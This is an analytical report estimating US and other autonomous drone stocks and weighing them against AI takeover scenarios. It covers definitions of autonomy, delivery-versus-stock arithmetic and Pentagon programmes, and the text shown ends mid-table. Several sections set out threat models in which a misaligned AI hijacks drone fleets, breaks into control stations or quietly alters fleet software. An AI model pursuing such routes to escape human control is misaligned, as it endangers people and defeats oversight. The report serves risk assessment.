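# Estimating Autonomous Weapon Stocks Through the 2030s and Their Weight in AI Takeover Scenarios

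## What is being estimated, and why it bears on AI takeover

Autonomous weapons are uncrewed machines that can carry out at least part of an attack, such as navigating or homing on a target, without a human steering them. Small, cheap drones have become mass-produced since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the larger military powers now plan to buy on a similar scale. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that the US Defense Department wants to grow its stockpile from thousands of units to millions.

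This report addresses two questions: how many autonomous weapons will exist through the 2030s, and how many it would take to change the outcome if an AI system tried to seize power by force. Counting them is hard mainly because governments publicise their plans far more readily than their inventories. Judging the significance of a given number is harder still, because it depends on what the weapons can do, who could command them at once, and what the AI would be trying to achieve.

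### Misaligned AI and takeover scenarios

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give a system a goal that only approximates what they want, or the system may learn the wrong general lesson from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A misaligned AI need not be malicious. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry mainly about an AI whose goals harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need. Misalignment also differs from misuse, in which humans turn a working system to a harmful end. Grey and Segerie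 (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify autonomous weapons as a misuse risk, and a general who sent a drone fleet against a parliament would be misusing it. This report is concerned with an AI that orders such an attack against the general's wishes.

A takeover scenario describes how an AI might gain lasting control over a state or the world against human wishes. An AI that hijacked a drone squadron for an afternoon, until technicians cut its connection, might kill many people, but this would not be a takeover because its control would not last. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) likewise ties AI catastrophe to humanity's loss of control over its own future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) summarizes the usual argument that AIs able to outsmart humans, with goals that conflict with human interests, may prefer a world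 they control and so may disempower the people trying to control them. The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025 with two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. They present it as one of many possible futures.

Experts disagree about how likely an AI takeover is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some who find human extinction plausible and others who expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) reviews 19 empirical studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation and judges loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability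 of losing control, and the evidence covers only systems available up to mid-2025. An estimate of weapon stocks cannot settle the disagreement, but it can show how much difference the weapons would make if an AI did attempt a takeover.

### Why weapons that already exist enter the argument

An AI system is software running on servers, so it needs some means of physical force to overpower people who resist. It could persuade or pay humans to act for it, or try to make a pathogen. It could have factories build machines to its own design, though that takes time and is hard to hide. Or it could take over weapons that a state has already built and armed.

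Ready-made autonomous weapons lower the level of ability an AI needs for a violent takeover, and the size of the stock helps determine by how much. Some people who take the danger of AI takeover very seriously argue that the number of armed drones would hardly matter, because an AI capable of defeating humanity would have so many other ways to do it. That objection is fair if the AI is vastly more capable than its opponents, but it is weaker for an AI of more modest ability, which might be unable to design a pathogen but able to send orders to a fleet already in the field.

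*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives drones and robots several roles in its scenarios. In one, rival states hand control of their borders to AI-run fleets of tens of millions of drones, programmed to strike back when an opponent crosses a set line. The automatic counterattacks spread into a world war. In another, two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of humans sides with them, and together they win the war that follows. In a third, a robotics company uses drones to spread a lethal pathogen. These scenarios illustrate what could happen, but Critch and Tsimerman do not calculate whether tens of millions of drones would be enough, or whether fewer would be.

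The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a severe loss of control would require an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The most important features of that environment are how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. A large drone fleet under AI command would rate high on all three, while a fleet of the same size kept in locked crates, with its batteries stored elsewhere, would not.

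Competition is the usual explanation for why a state would give an AI such access. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race military leaders will find AI systems faster than human operators, possibly cheaper and free of human limits, and will replace the humans. It argues that operations will then become too opaque and complex for meaningful oversight. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), expects promises to keep a human in the loop to fail, as earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet did.

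Smaller wars could also raise the risk of losing control of AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that a state worn down by long fighting may let AI fill gaps in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, which would give a misaligned system more information, power and autonomy. The paper calls the link between such wars and loss of control the most speculative of the three it examines, and adds that the effect could reverse if AI assists human decision-makers and effective oversight survives.

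Not everyone considers this a race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre noted that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence budget, and described the US-China rivalry as a contest over which military can adopt the technology. The number of weapons depends more on the rate of buying than on what the rivalry is called, and that rate could be high under either description.

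Autonomous weapons could also make a coup less dependent on soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the broader point that automating key state functions could reduce the human buy-in needed to seize or consolidate power. Armed force is the clearest example of such a function.

### The kinds of machine

An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers through a live video feed. It generally carries its explosive into the target and is destroyed in the blast. A long-range one-way attack drone also destroys itself on impact, but it looks more like a small aeroplane and flies hundreds of kilometres or more, mostly along a route its crew programs before launch. Both are "one-way attack drones", so that phrase alone could refer to either weapon.

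Uncrewed combat aircraft are larger and more expensive, and most designs return to base after a mission. Some are meant to fly beside piloted fighters, such as the US Air Force's planned "collaborative combat aircraft" (The Nation, 2024). Uncrewed vessels operate on or under the sea. Some carry sensors or missiles, and others carry explosives and ram ships. Ground robots move on wheels or tracks and haul supplies, lay mines or carry machine guns.

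Adding all of these into one total gives a number with little meaning. A one-way drone is used up in a single attack, like a round of ammunition, while a ground robot that survives a fight can be used again. Military planners call a machine "attritable" when it is cheap enough that commanders accept losing it, and attritable machines are the ones that armed forces buy by the hundred thousand. Analysts therefore have to count each kind separately until they have some way to compare what the machines can do. They also have to decide how much of a mission a machine must handle alone to count as autonomous, since an FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to its target is not.

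In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre says warfare will probably shift over the next several decades to swarms of networked drones in the air, on land, at sea and undersea. That would matter a great deal for takeover scenarios, because one actor can direct weapons on a common network more easily than weapons with separate pilots.

### Announced, funded, ordered, delivered, held in stock

News reports use five different figures for drones. The announced figure is how many a government or official says it intends to acquire. The funded figure is how many the approved money would buy at the expected price. The ordered figure is how many are in signed contracts, and the delivered figure is how many makers have handed to the armed forces within some period. The stock is how many usable drones the forces hold at one moment.

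Figures for drones ordered, delivered, stockpiled and deployed are easy to confuse. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the US Defense Department, said that it would be "dealing with" large numbers of one-way attack systems within the year (quoted by Oliverio). The next day IANS's *US plans millions of drones for future wars* (2026), an Indian news agency report, described a plan to "deploy" them. Deployed drones are in the hands of troops, but a department can be dealing with drones it has only ordered. Oliverio's article mentions a request for money, a planned purchase, expected deliveries and a stockpile within a few paragraphs. Dividing the whole budget request for the drone programme by the price of a drone would give far too many drones, because the request also covers defences against drones, logistics and personnel.

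A hypothetical example shows how large the gap can become. A government with no drones announces that it will acquire 1,000,000 in three years. Parliament approves $1.2 billion, enough for 600,000 at the planned price of $2,000 each. Manufacturers charge $2,400, so the ministry can order only 500,000. Motors and batteries run short, and the factories deliver 100,000 a year. Each drone lasts about a year before troops crash it in training, give it to an ally or scrap it because its radio is out of date.

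| Figure | Number after three years | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1,000,000 | |
| Funded | 600,000 | Parliament approves part of the plan |
| Ordered | 500,000 | The price rises by a fifth |
| Delivered | 300,000 | Factories run short of parts |
| Held in stock | 100,000 | Two years' worth of drones are already gone |

Nobody has lied here, and a newspaper could report any of the five numbers. The delivery ratio is the number delivered by a given date divided by the number promised or ordered for that date. It is 0.3 using the number announced and 0.6 using the number contracted, so the ratio is useful only if the denominator is stated.

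The last step in the table causes the most trouble, because deliveries and stock are different kinds of quantity. Deliveries are a flow, so many machines per year. A stock is a level. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at its start plus deliveries, minus everything that the forces used, lost, retired or gave away in between. Once deliveries have run at a steady rate for longer than the machines last, the sum settles into a short rule:

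stock = deliveries per year × holding time in years

Holding time is the average time between a machine's delivery and its use, loss or retirement. In the example it is one year, so deliveries of 100,000 a year give the stock of 100,000 in the table. If the country were at war and its troops used up each drone about a month after delivery, the same deliveries would support a stock of about 8,300. If the drones were stored and stayed usable for five years, none would have expired after three years of deliveries, and the stock would be 300,000, or 36 times as large. A country that fires most of the drones it builds can therefore produce more than a rival at peace and still hold fewer.

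### The order of work

The first step in an estimate is to decide which machines count, since a rule that includes every remotely piloted quadcopter will give a far larger total than one that requires some ability to attack unaided. The next step is to find delivery figures. These are harder to find than announcements and budgets, but they are a closer measure of the stock, and outsiders can sometimes check them against contract records or wartime use. The current stock can then be estimated from deliveries and how long each machine stays in stock. Projecting it to 2039 also requires assumptions about how fast production will grow and how soon older machines will become useless.

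Estimating fighting power from a projected stock means allowing for the machines that fail, miss or are jammed, and for the share that a single actor could direct at the same time. The last step is to compare the result with what each route to takeover would need. For example, killing the leaders of one government takes far fewer machines than holding down a population for years.

Each step of the estimate has its own error, and the errors multiply. If deliveries, holding time and the share under one control are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be off by a factor of eight when all three err the same way. If the errors are independent, a typical combined error is a little over a factor of three. Ranges that wide are still enough to answer some questions. For example, an AI that could reach somewhere between 50,000 and 500,000 drones would have enough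 for a takeover route that needs 5,000, but not for one that needs ten million.

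## Deciding which weapons to count as autonomous

The choice of which machines to count can change an estimate by more than the errors in all the later steps. The word "autonomous" does little to settle that choice. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the term has no agreed meaning, and people routinely conflate the narrower terms that were supposed to help.

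### Degrees of autonomy

Under remote piloting, a person watches a drone's video feed and steers the drone all the way to the target. With automatic navigation, the drone holds its course and follows a route, but a person still chooses what it will hit, either by taking over near the end or by entering coordinates before launch. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the last part of the flight, even if the connection fails.

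Automatic target recognition is software that picks out vehicles or people in the camera image. By itself, it only shows the pilot possible targets. A drone that combines it with navigation and guidance, and is permitted to act on the result, can search an area, choose a target and attack it with nobody involved after launch.

Coordination is separate from how much each drone can do alone. A group of drones could share a map and divide up the work while people approve every strike, and a single drone could choose its own target without communicating with another. Coordinated groups, or swarms, are also less advanced than their publicity suggests. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes swarming in Ukraine as immature, vulnerable to jamming and still controlled by at least one pilot. The head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes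 drone guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

### The US definition and a rival from the UN talks

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A drone that uses terminal guidance to hit a target its pilot chose is therefore semi-autonomous.

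The line between the two categories depends on how precisely the human chooses the target. A soldier who sends a drone after a particular column of tanks has selected a target group, but one who tells it to attack any tank of a certain model has not. A drone that can carry out the second order is autonomous, even if an operator can step in and stop the attack. Many weapons can switch between modes, and the directive generally requires senior officials to approve any weapon that has an autonomous mode, even if it also has a semi-autonomous one. A count for takeover scenarios should likewise classify each weapon by the most autonomous mode installed, because an AI in control of the weapon could change the setting.

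These definitions may already be out of date. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. In a letter that month, US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. If a new text changes the definitions, the official number of autonomous weapons could rise or fall even if the weapons themselves stay the same.

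*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for a much broader definition that also covers the software that commands drones. A program on a server that picked targets and sent drones to hit them would then be an autonomous weapon, even if the drones were simple. Such a program is close to what worries people about AI takeover, but including it makes counting harder, since one program could direct ten drones or a hundred thousand.

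The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that no definition of autonomous weapons is generally accepted in international talks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential definition from the UN discussions that is far stricter than the American one. It requires a system to expand its capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention. The paper objects that such thresholds exclude most weapons that armies have fielded or soon will. A count under that definition would be close to zero, and a state could accept a ban on weapons that meet it while buying a million drones that choose their own targets.

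Critics of the US definition have the opposite complaint, that it is broad enough to cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. This is a fair criticism of the one-sentence definition but less fair of the full directive, which does not apply to mines and classes homing missiles as semi-autonomous when crews fire them so that the chosen target is the only one the seeker is likely to find.

### Why people still steer most drones in Ukraine

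Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed machines a year, most of them FPV drones, and Steckler describes the vast majority as far from autonomous. Cost and weight are much of the reason, since a small, expendable drone cannot carry the sensors, computer and batteries that good autonomy needs. The best object-detection software that runs on small onboard computers performs roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions. More sophisticated models might be able to tell whether a tank is already a wreck, but they run too slowly. Camera navigation works best when an aircraft is high enough to match the ground to satellite images, and FPV drones fly low. Both armies also set out inflatable and plywood decoys. A human pilot can handle most of these problems without adding weight to the drone.

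Radio-controlled drones are vulnerable because they depend on a link to their pilots. The drone has to send video back and receive steering commands, and a jammer can drown out either signal. Hills and the curve of the Earth can block the signals too, and a drone is especially likely to lose contact as it drops towards its target. Terminal guidance lets it steer itself through that final approach. Jammers can also disrupt satellite navigation, which gives designers a reason to have the drone navigate by camera or by measuring its own motion.

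Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy. A growing number in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which a jammer cannot affect and which keeps the human fully in control. But the cable does not reduce the number of people needed for remote piloting. According to CSIS, one FPV strike takes a crew of three to six, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack.

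The financial case for some autonomy is strong. The Fourth Law sells its guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. If a basic drone costs $500 and 15% reach their targets, an army spends about $3,300 per arrival. If the module raises the price to $800 and the arrival rate to 75%, the army spends about $1,070. This calculation combines one product's price with an arrival rate that may come from other products, and a drone that reaches its target does not always destroy it. Even so, the module would pay for itself if it raised the arrival rate from 15% to 24%.

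### How many drones have these functions

Recent accounts describe AI assistance as common but are vague about how common it is. Steckler writes that "many" FPV drones now include some AI. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere", but warned that it can make mistakes. CSIS describes target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine. These descriptions are hard to turn into a percentage, partly because "AI" could mean software that helps a pilot spot a truck or software that flies the drone into it.

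Records of particular models are more exact, but they cover a small part of the war. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, reports that Bumblebee drones, which can carry out the final attack autonomously, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights for Ukraine by spring 2025 and thousands more since. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS. Even at 200,000 a month, it would use a thousand in under four hours. Open-source trackers recorded about 2,800 strikes through mid-2024 by Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, which is a drone that can circle an area before it attacks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the Lancet reportedly has autonomous targeting, but the strike count doesn't show how often crews used it. These figures show that the technology has been used in combat, but they are consistent with autonomous drones making up either 5%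 or 50% of the total.

The evidence on drones that choose their own targets is thinner and less consistent. CSIS says that nobody has fielded full autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, with a model called the V2U, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. *What happens when war gets automated?*, from the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, calls "slaughterbots" a regular feature of Ukraine's battlefields. Steckler, who interviewed people with experience in Ukraine, says that every uncrewed system there still needs at least one human pilot. Steckler's account deserves more weight because it sets out which tasks the software performs, while "slaughterbot" could describe any drone that kills. The share of drones that select targets unaided is probably small, but it may not be zero.

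### Narrow, middle and wide counts

Since no single definition suits every takeover scenario, it is better to keep three counts.

The narrow count includes weapons that can select and attack targets unaided, using software on board. It is close to the US definition.

The middle count includes every weapon that can finish an attack without a radio link. It adds drones with terminal guidance and long-range drones that fly to coordinates entered before launch. Fibre-optic drones rely on a cable instead of a radio link, so they belong in this count only if they can finish an attack after the cable breaks.

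The wide count adds any other uncrewed weapon that new software could make autonomous, whether the software runs on the drone or at the station that controls it.

The argument for the narrow count is that these weapons need the least from whoever launches them, so an AI with few human helpers and poor communications could launch them and do nothing more. The count also avoids treating every cheap quadcopter as an autonomous weapon. Its flaw is that it assumes humans will keep control of the drones they pilot. An AI that broke into a control station might watch the video and steer the drones itself, even if they had no autonomy of their own.

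The middle count allows for the defenders' response. If an AI seized a drone fleet, a government would first try to jam or cut the fleet's links. Drones that depend on a pilot would then crash or drift, while those already flying to fixed coordinates or locked on to a target would keep going. The AI would need the link only long enough to assign targets. But terminal guidance, which keeps a drone locked on to its target, works only near the end of a flight, so jamming further out would still stop many drones. Fixed coordinates work well for hitting buildings but poorly for hitting people who move.

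The wide count suits scenarios in which an AI has had time to prepare. Software updates can change a fleet much faster than factories can, and the channels for sending them already exist. Ruzic reports that German contractors now send updates directly into the war in Ukraine in response to combat experience. The Department of Defense evidently expects some existing weapons to be made autonomous, since its directive requires a new review when that happens. But many cheap drones may lack the processor to run better software, and a pilot with simple goggles and a handset may have no computer that an AI could take over. Someone would have to fit those drones with new parts.

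The table applies the three counts to a stock of 1,000,000 attack drones. The shares are chosen to illustrate the arithmetic, and the sources above do not support any of them as an estimate.

| Count | Assumed share | Drones counted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2% | 20,000 |
| Middle | 20% | 200,000 |
| Wide | 80% | 800,000 |

The widest definition gives a count 40 times that of the narrowest for the same stock of drones. If a takeover route needs 100,000 drones, the choice of definition determines whether there are enough, even before accounting for jamming, breakdowns or drones outside the AI's control.

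The shares could also change quickly. At The Fourth Law's price, fitting guidance modules to the 800,000 drones outside the middle count would cost $240 million. A great power could easily afford that, though refitting would take a lot of labour and some models might not accept the module. A forecast that holds the share constant while the stock grows could therefore miss most of the increase in autonomous weapons.

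The middle count is the best single figure for a takeover attempt that begins with little warning. It includes drones that could keep operating if their control link were cut and leaves out those that would first need an upgrade. The wide count is better if the AI could spend months altering software unnoticed.

### Interceptors, reconnaissance drones and civilian drones

Interceptor drones destroy other drones in the air. Many could qualify for the narrow count, because defence against a fast or massed attack leaves little time for a human to choose targets. The Department of Defense makes such weapons easier to approve by exempting some defensive weapons from its senior review, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Interceptors should have their own line, because they could otherwise come to dominate the narrow count while adding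 little ability to attack anyone on the ground. They would still matter in a takeover, since an AI could use them to shoot down drones still under government control. An interceptor that can also strike ground targets belongs with the attack drones.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it excludes reconnaissance drones that carry no munitions. Leaving these drones out of the weapons total is reasonable, but an attacking force would be much weaker without them. Ruzic reports that in January 2026 a Lancet destroyed an anti-aircraft gun in Ukraine's Kharkiv region after reconnaissance aircraft sent the gun's coordinates. An estimate should note how many reconnaissance drones a force has and count as weapons only those that also carry munitions.

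Civilian drones are excluded from all three counts until someone arms them. Software can make a camera drone follow a person, but someone still has to attach the explosive. A hobby quadcopter that an army has bought and fitted with a grenade counts as a weapon. The millions still in private hands are better treated as drones that an AI could turn into weapons if it had human helpers and explosives.

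Ordinary missiles are harder to classify, because a cruise missile can finish an attack without a radio link and differs from a long-range one-way drone mainly in price and speed. Leaving missiles out follows custom more than logic. Excluding them would barely change a tally of Russian launches, since CSIS reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles in October 2025, a ratio of nearly 24 to one.

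### Reporting by class

Even under a consistent definition, a total is a poor measure if it combines very different machines. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 quadcopters weighing 2 kg each and 1,000 jet-sized aircraft weighing 10 tonnes each. The aircraft make up 0.1% of the total number but five-sixths of the total weight. If the country scrapped every aircraft and bought another 1,000 quadcopters, the total number would stay the same.

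Counting by cost would not solve the problem, because weapons with the same total cost can do different things. Ruzic gives a price of more than $30 million for an MQ-9 Reaper, a large, reusable US drone, and $30,000–$35,000 for a Lancet, so one Reaper costs as much as roughly 900 Lancets. A Reaper can patrol far from its base for hours, while 900 Lancets could hit hundreds of places at once, destroying themselves in the process. A small quadcopter can follow someone through a window, which neither a Reaper nor a Lancet can do.

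It is more useful to give separate narrow, middle and wide figures for each class. Most of the examples below come from a survey of military AI systems by Simmons-Edler and colleagues.

| Class | Example | Used up in an attack? | Where it usually falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack drones | FPV drones, Lancet | Mostly | Wide, or middle with terminal guidance |
| Long-range one-way attack drones | Shahed-type drones | Yes | Middle |
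| Uncrewed combat aircraft | XQ-58A Valkyrie (US) | Usually not | Depends on the model |
| Armed vessels | JARI-USV-A (China) | Some | Depends on the model |
| Armed ground robots | Uran-9 (Russia) | Usually not | Depends on the model |
| Interceptors | Merops AS3 | Often | Separate line |

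## United States: from announced to delivered

The Pentagon runs a public website that tracks orders and deliveries for one of its largest drone programmes. Outsiders can compare what officials promised with what manufacturers shipped, at least for small attack drones. Most other US purchases are harder to follow, and one is largely secret.

### Replicator

In August 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator Initiative. To counter China's military build-up, it aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in the air and at sea, within 18 to 24 months. The 24-month deadline fell in August 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reported that around that time T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator until early summer, said the team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters"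 and that thousands more were on contract. The department did not confirm Allen's remarks.

These phrases are imprecise, but they limit what the delivery ratio could have been. If "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the ratio was below 50% when Allen left. If the department had meant 3,000 and received 500, it was about 17%. The ratio at the deadline may have been higher, since factories were still delivering. In *Move Fast and Scale*, their insiders' history of the initiative, Hicks and Sherman write that they cannot say whether industry met the goal after they left office in January 2025. The department withheld most details to keep them from China, and some members of Congress complained that they also had trouble getting information.

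Hicks and Sherman, her former speechwriter, argue that Replicator was meant both to buy drones and to prove that the Pentagon could move a weapon from prototype to mass production quickly. Confirming that commanders need a weapon and then choosing one normally takes a year or two, because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's staff had the offices work at the same time, and Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after the announcement. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that a 2025 budget law put another $4–8 billion into the same kinds of weapon.

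That estimate is their own reading of budget lines that do not mention Replicator, and they have an interest in the initiative's reputation. Still, Replicator plausibly made later purchases easier. A projection should include faster procurement because it raises future deliveries, but it did not increase the number of drones that troops had in August 2025.

### The Drone Dominance Program

If Replicator bought 3,000 machines for its $1 billion, each cost more than $300,000, including a share of the software that the initiative also paid for. The Drone Dominance Program, which Defense Secretary Hegseth launched in 2025, has a similar budget but buys small one-way attack drones that cost about a hundredth as much. Lopez (2025), in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, described the original plan to buy about 340,000 drones for $1 billion over two years.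 Each of the programme's four rounds starts with a competition, called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the drones, and the highest-ranked companies then receive orders. The order was to grow from 30,000 drones in the first round to 150,000 in the last, and the price per drone was to fall from $5,000 to $2,300.

The targets have since become less ambitious. The Drone Dominance Program website now gives a total of over 200,000 drones by 2027. In June 2026 the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* gave a final price of about $3,000. ("War Department" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The 200,000 could be a smaller goal. It could also be a milestone on the way to 340,000, because the fourth competition will probably not take place until late 2027 and its winners will then need months to build their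 drones.

Travis Metz, the programme's director, told senators in early March 2026 that the department planned to order 30,000 drones after the first competition and receive them over the next five months (DefenseScoop, 2026). The public tracker has shown lower numbers.

| Date | Drones ordered | Drones shipped or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (plan) | 30,000 | – |
| June 2026 | 20,000 | 2,960 |
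| 25 August 2026 | 22,320 | 13,440 |

The June figures come from Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026), and the August figures come from Roblin's *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The War Department also quoted Metz in June as saying "We have ordered 30,000". Officials were still using that number in September.

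Part of the gap in June existed because Napatree, the company in third place, had no contract. By late August, Perennial Autonomy had replaced Napatree, and the total had risen by 2,320. Perennial's order probably explains the rise, since that is about what a third-placed company would receive if Neros, in second place, had an order for 2,400.

This leaves 7,680 drones unaccounted for. The programme had promised extra orders to companies that delivered early, and in August it gave Neros one for 2,000 drones, which may not be in the tracker's total. Officials may have set aside part of the 30,000 for such bonuses, or kept quoting the planned number after signing contracts for fewer, but both explanations are guesses. The tracker's 22,320 is the better figure for orders because it comes from a list of contracts with named companies.

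The delivery ratio on 25 August depends on which number goes underneath:

- 13,440 ÷ 22,320 = 60% of the drones on the order tracker
- 13,440 ÷ 30,000 = 45% of the drones announced

The first ratio measures how well manufacturers met their contracts, which required half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months had passed, so the ratio should have been 100%. The second ratio is more useful for judging how far to discount the next Pentagon announcement, because it also counts announced drones that were never contracted.

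Most of the missing drones were late, not cancelled. Manufacturers delivered about 10,500 drones between the June and August counts, roughly 3,500–5,000 a month. At that pace they would have delivered the remaining 8,880 by about mid-November. But troops cannot always use a delivered drone. Three companies, including top-ranked Skycutter, had delivered drones that the department had not yet formally accepted. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with components or the paperwork may have been slow.

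### The shortage of parts made outside China

Roblin attributes most of the delay to a shortage of parts. US defence law bars the military from using Chinese components in these drones, and American and European suppliers do not make enough alternatives. The scarce parts include motors, batteries, computer chips, sensors, navigation systems and electronic motor-speed controllers. Ukraine and Russia avoid this problem by buying cheap, mass-produced parts from China, which largely explains how they build so many drones.

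A shortage like this affects nearly every manufacturer at once. Adding another drone company helps little if it must compete for the same motors, and existing companies cannot use their spare assembly lines. Officials knew about the problem when they designed the programme. They expected suppliers to expand in response to large, regular orders, and accepted that early rounds would strain the market.

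It is too soon to say whether this is working. Neros, which had prepared early for mass production, delivered its whole order by July, and two other companies had finished by late August. Most of the remaining eight had delivered only about half of their orders. This suggests that a well-prepared company can find enough parts for a few thousand drones, but it does not show that the industry can find enough for hundreds of thousands.

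The second round will be a harder test of delivery because the orders are larger. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported in September that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, nearly three times as many as it ordered in the first round. The drones have improved. All 11 models in the long-distance part of the second competition flew 15 km, while only 24% of drones in the first competition reached 10 km. Neros and Perennial Autonomy had the highest scores, according to Terrill (2026) in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*. Both also had first-round orders, and Perennial had not yet delivered any of the drones in its order when Roblin checked.

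Even if the department orders all 60,000, the two rounds will total about 80,000–90,000 drones, well short of the "hundreds of thousands" that Hegseth said in October the department would be dealing with this year.

### How to read a headline about 25,000 systems

On 4 November 2026 the department announced what one of its offices had delivered that year to Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East. Seapower Magazine published the release as *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). "C-UAS" means counter-unmanned aerial systems, or equipment for stopping drones. The total includes this equipment, and the list in the release shows that it is not a count of autonomous weapons.

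| Type of system | Number delivered | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-drone systems | Over 24,000 | About 94% |
| One-way attack drones | Over 1,300 | About 5% |
| Surface and underwater vessels | Over 100 | Under 1% |

Only the 1,300 attack drones clearly belong in a count of weapons that could strike people or buildings. The vessels are for both reconnaissance and attack, and the release does not specify how many are armed. It also does not break down the counter-drone systems, some of which may be interceptor drones and others jammers or sensors.

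The 1,300 figure also measures deliveries rather than current stock. The United States fought a war with Iran in 2026, so its forces may have already fired some of these drones. The same drone could also be counted twice, once in a programme's contract total and again in another office's delivery announcement. Owen West heads both the office that made the deliveries and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps run Drone Dominance and coordinated Replicator.

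### The Army's plan for a million drones

In November 2025 Dan Driscoll, then Army secretary, told Reuters that the Army expected to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. He hoped it would then buy between half a million and several million a year. TWZ's *Army Sets Out To Buy A Million Drones By 2028* reported that Driscoll mainly meant small armed drones and wanted soldiers to treat them more like ammunition than expensive equipment. The article questioned whether the Army had the money, contracts or manufacturers to come close to the first million.

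A million drones in three years is about 28,000 a month. In the summer of 2026 the Drone Dominance manufacturers together were delivering 5,000 a month at best, so the Army would need more than five times their output. The million may also include drones that the Army receives through Drone Dominance, so adding the two plans to get 1.34 million could count many drones twice.

The million-drone goal has not led to known orders near that scale. Later news has been more about how the Army will buy drones. Driscoll planned a marketplace that would offer soldiers' inventions alongside commercial products (Fletcher, 2026, *Rapid scaling, soldier-led market key to US drone ambitions, Army secretary says*). By October the Army had an acting secretary, Adam Telle, who was promoting a website for buying drones (Nieberg, 2026, *In first public speech, acting Army Secretary promotes Amazon-like drone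 marketplace*). A website may help units buy drones faster, but they still need funding and manufacturers with drones to sell.

The plan could succeed in one sense without ever producing a million drones. Driscoll said that within one or two years the Army should have a supply chain that could make as many drones as it needed in a war. Its factories could stand partly idle in peacetime and would then add little to the current stock, but the country could use them to build a very large stock within months.

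### The budget requests

The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, includes $53.6 billion under the heading of Drone Dominance. This covers far more than the $1.1 billion series of competitions with the same name. Oliverio gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion |
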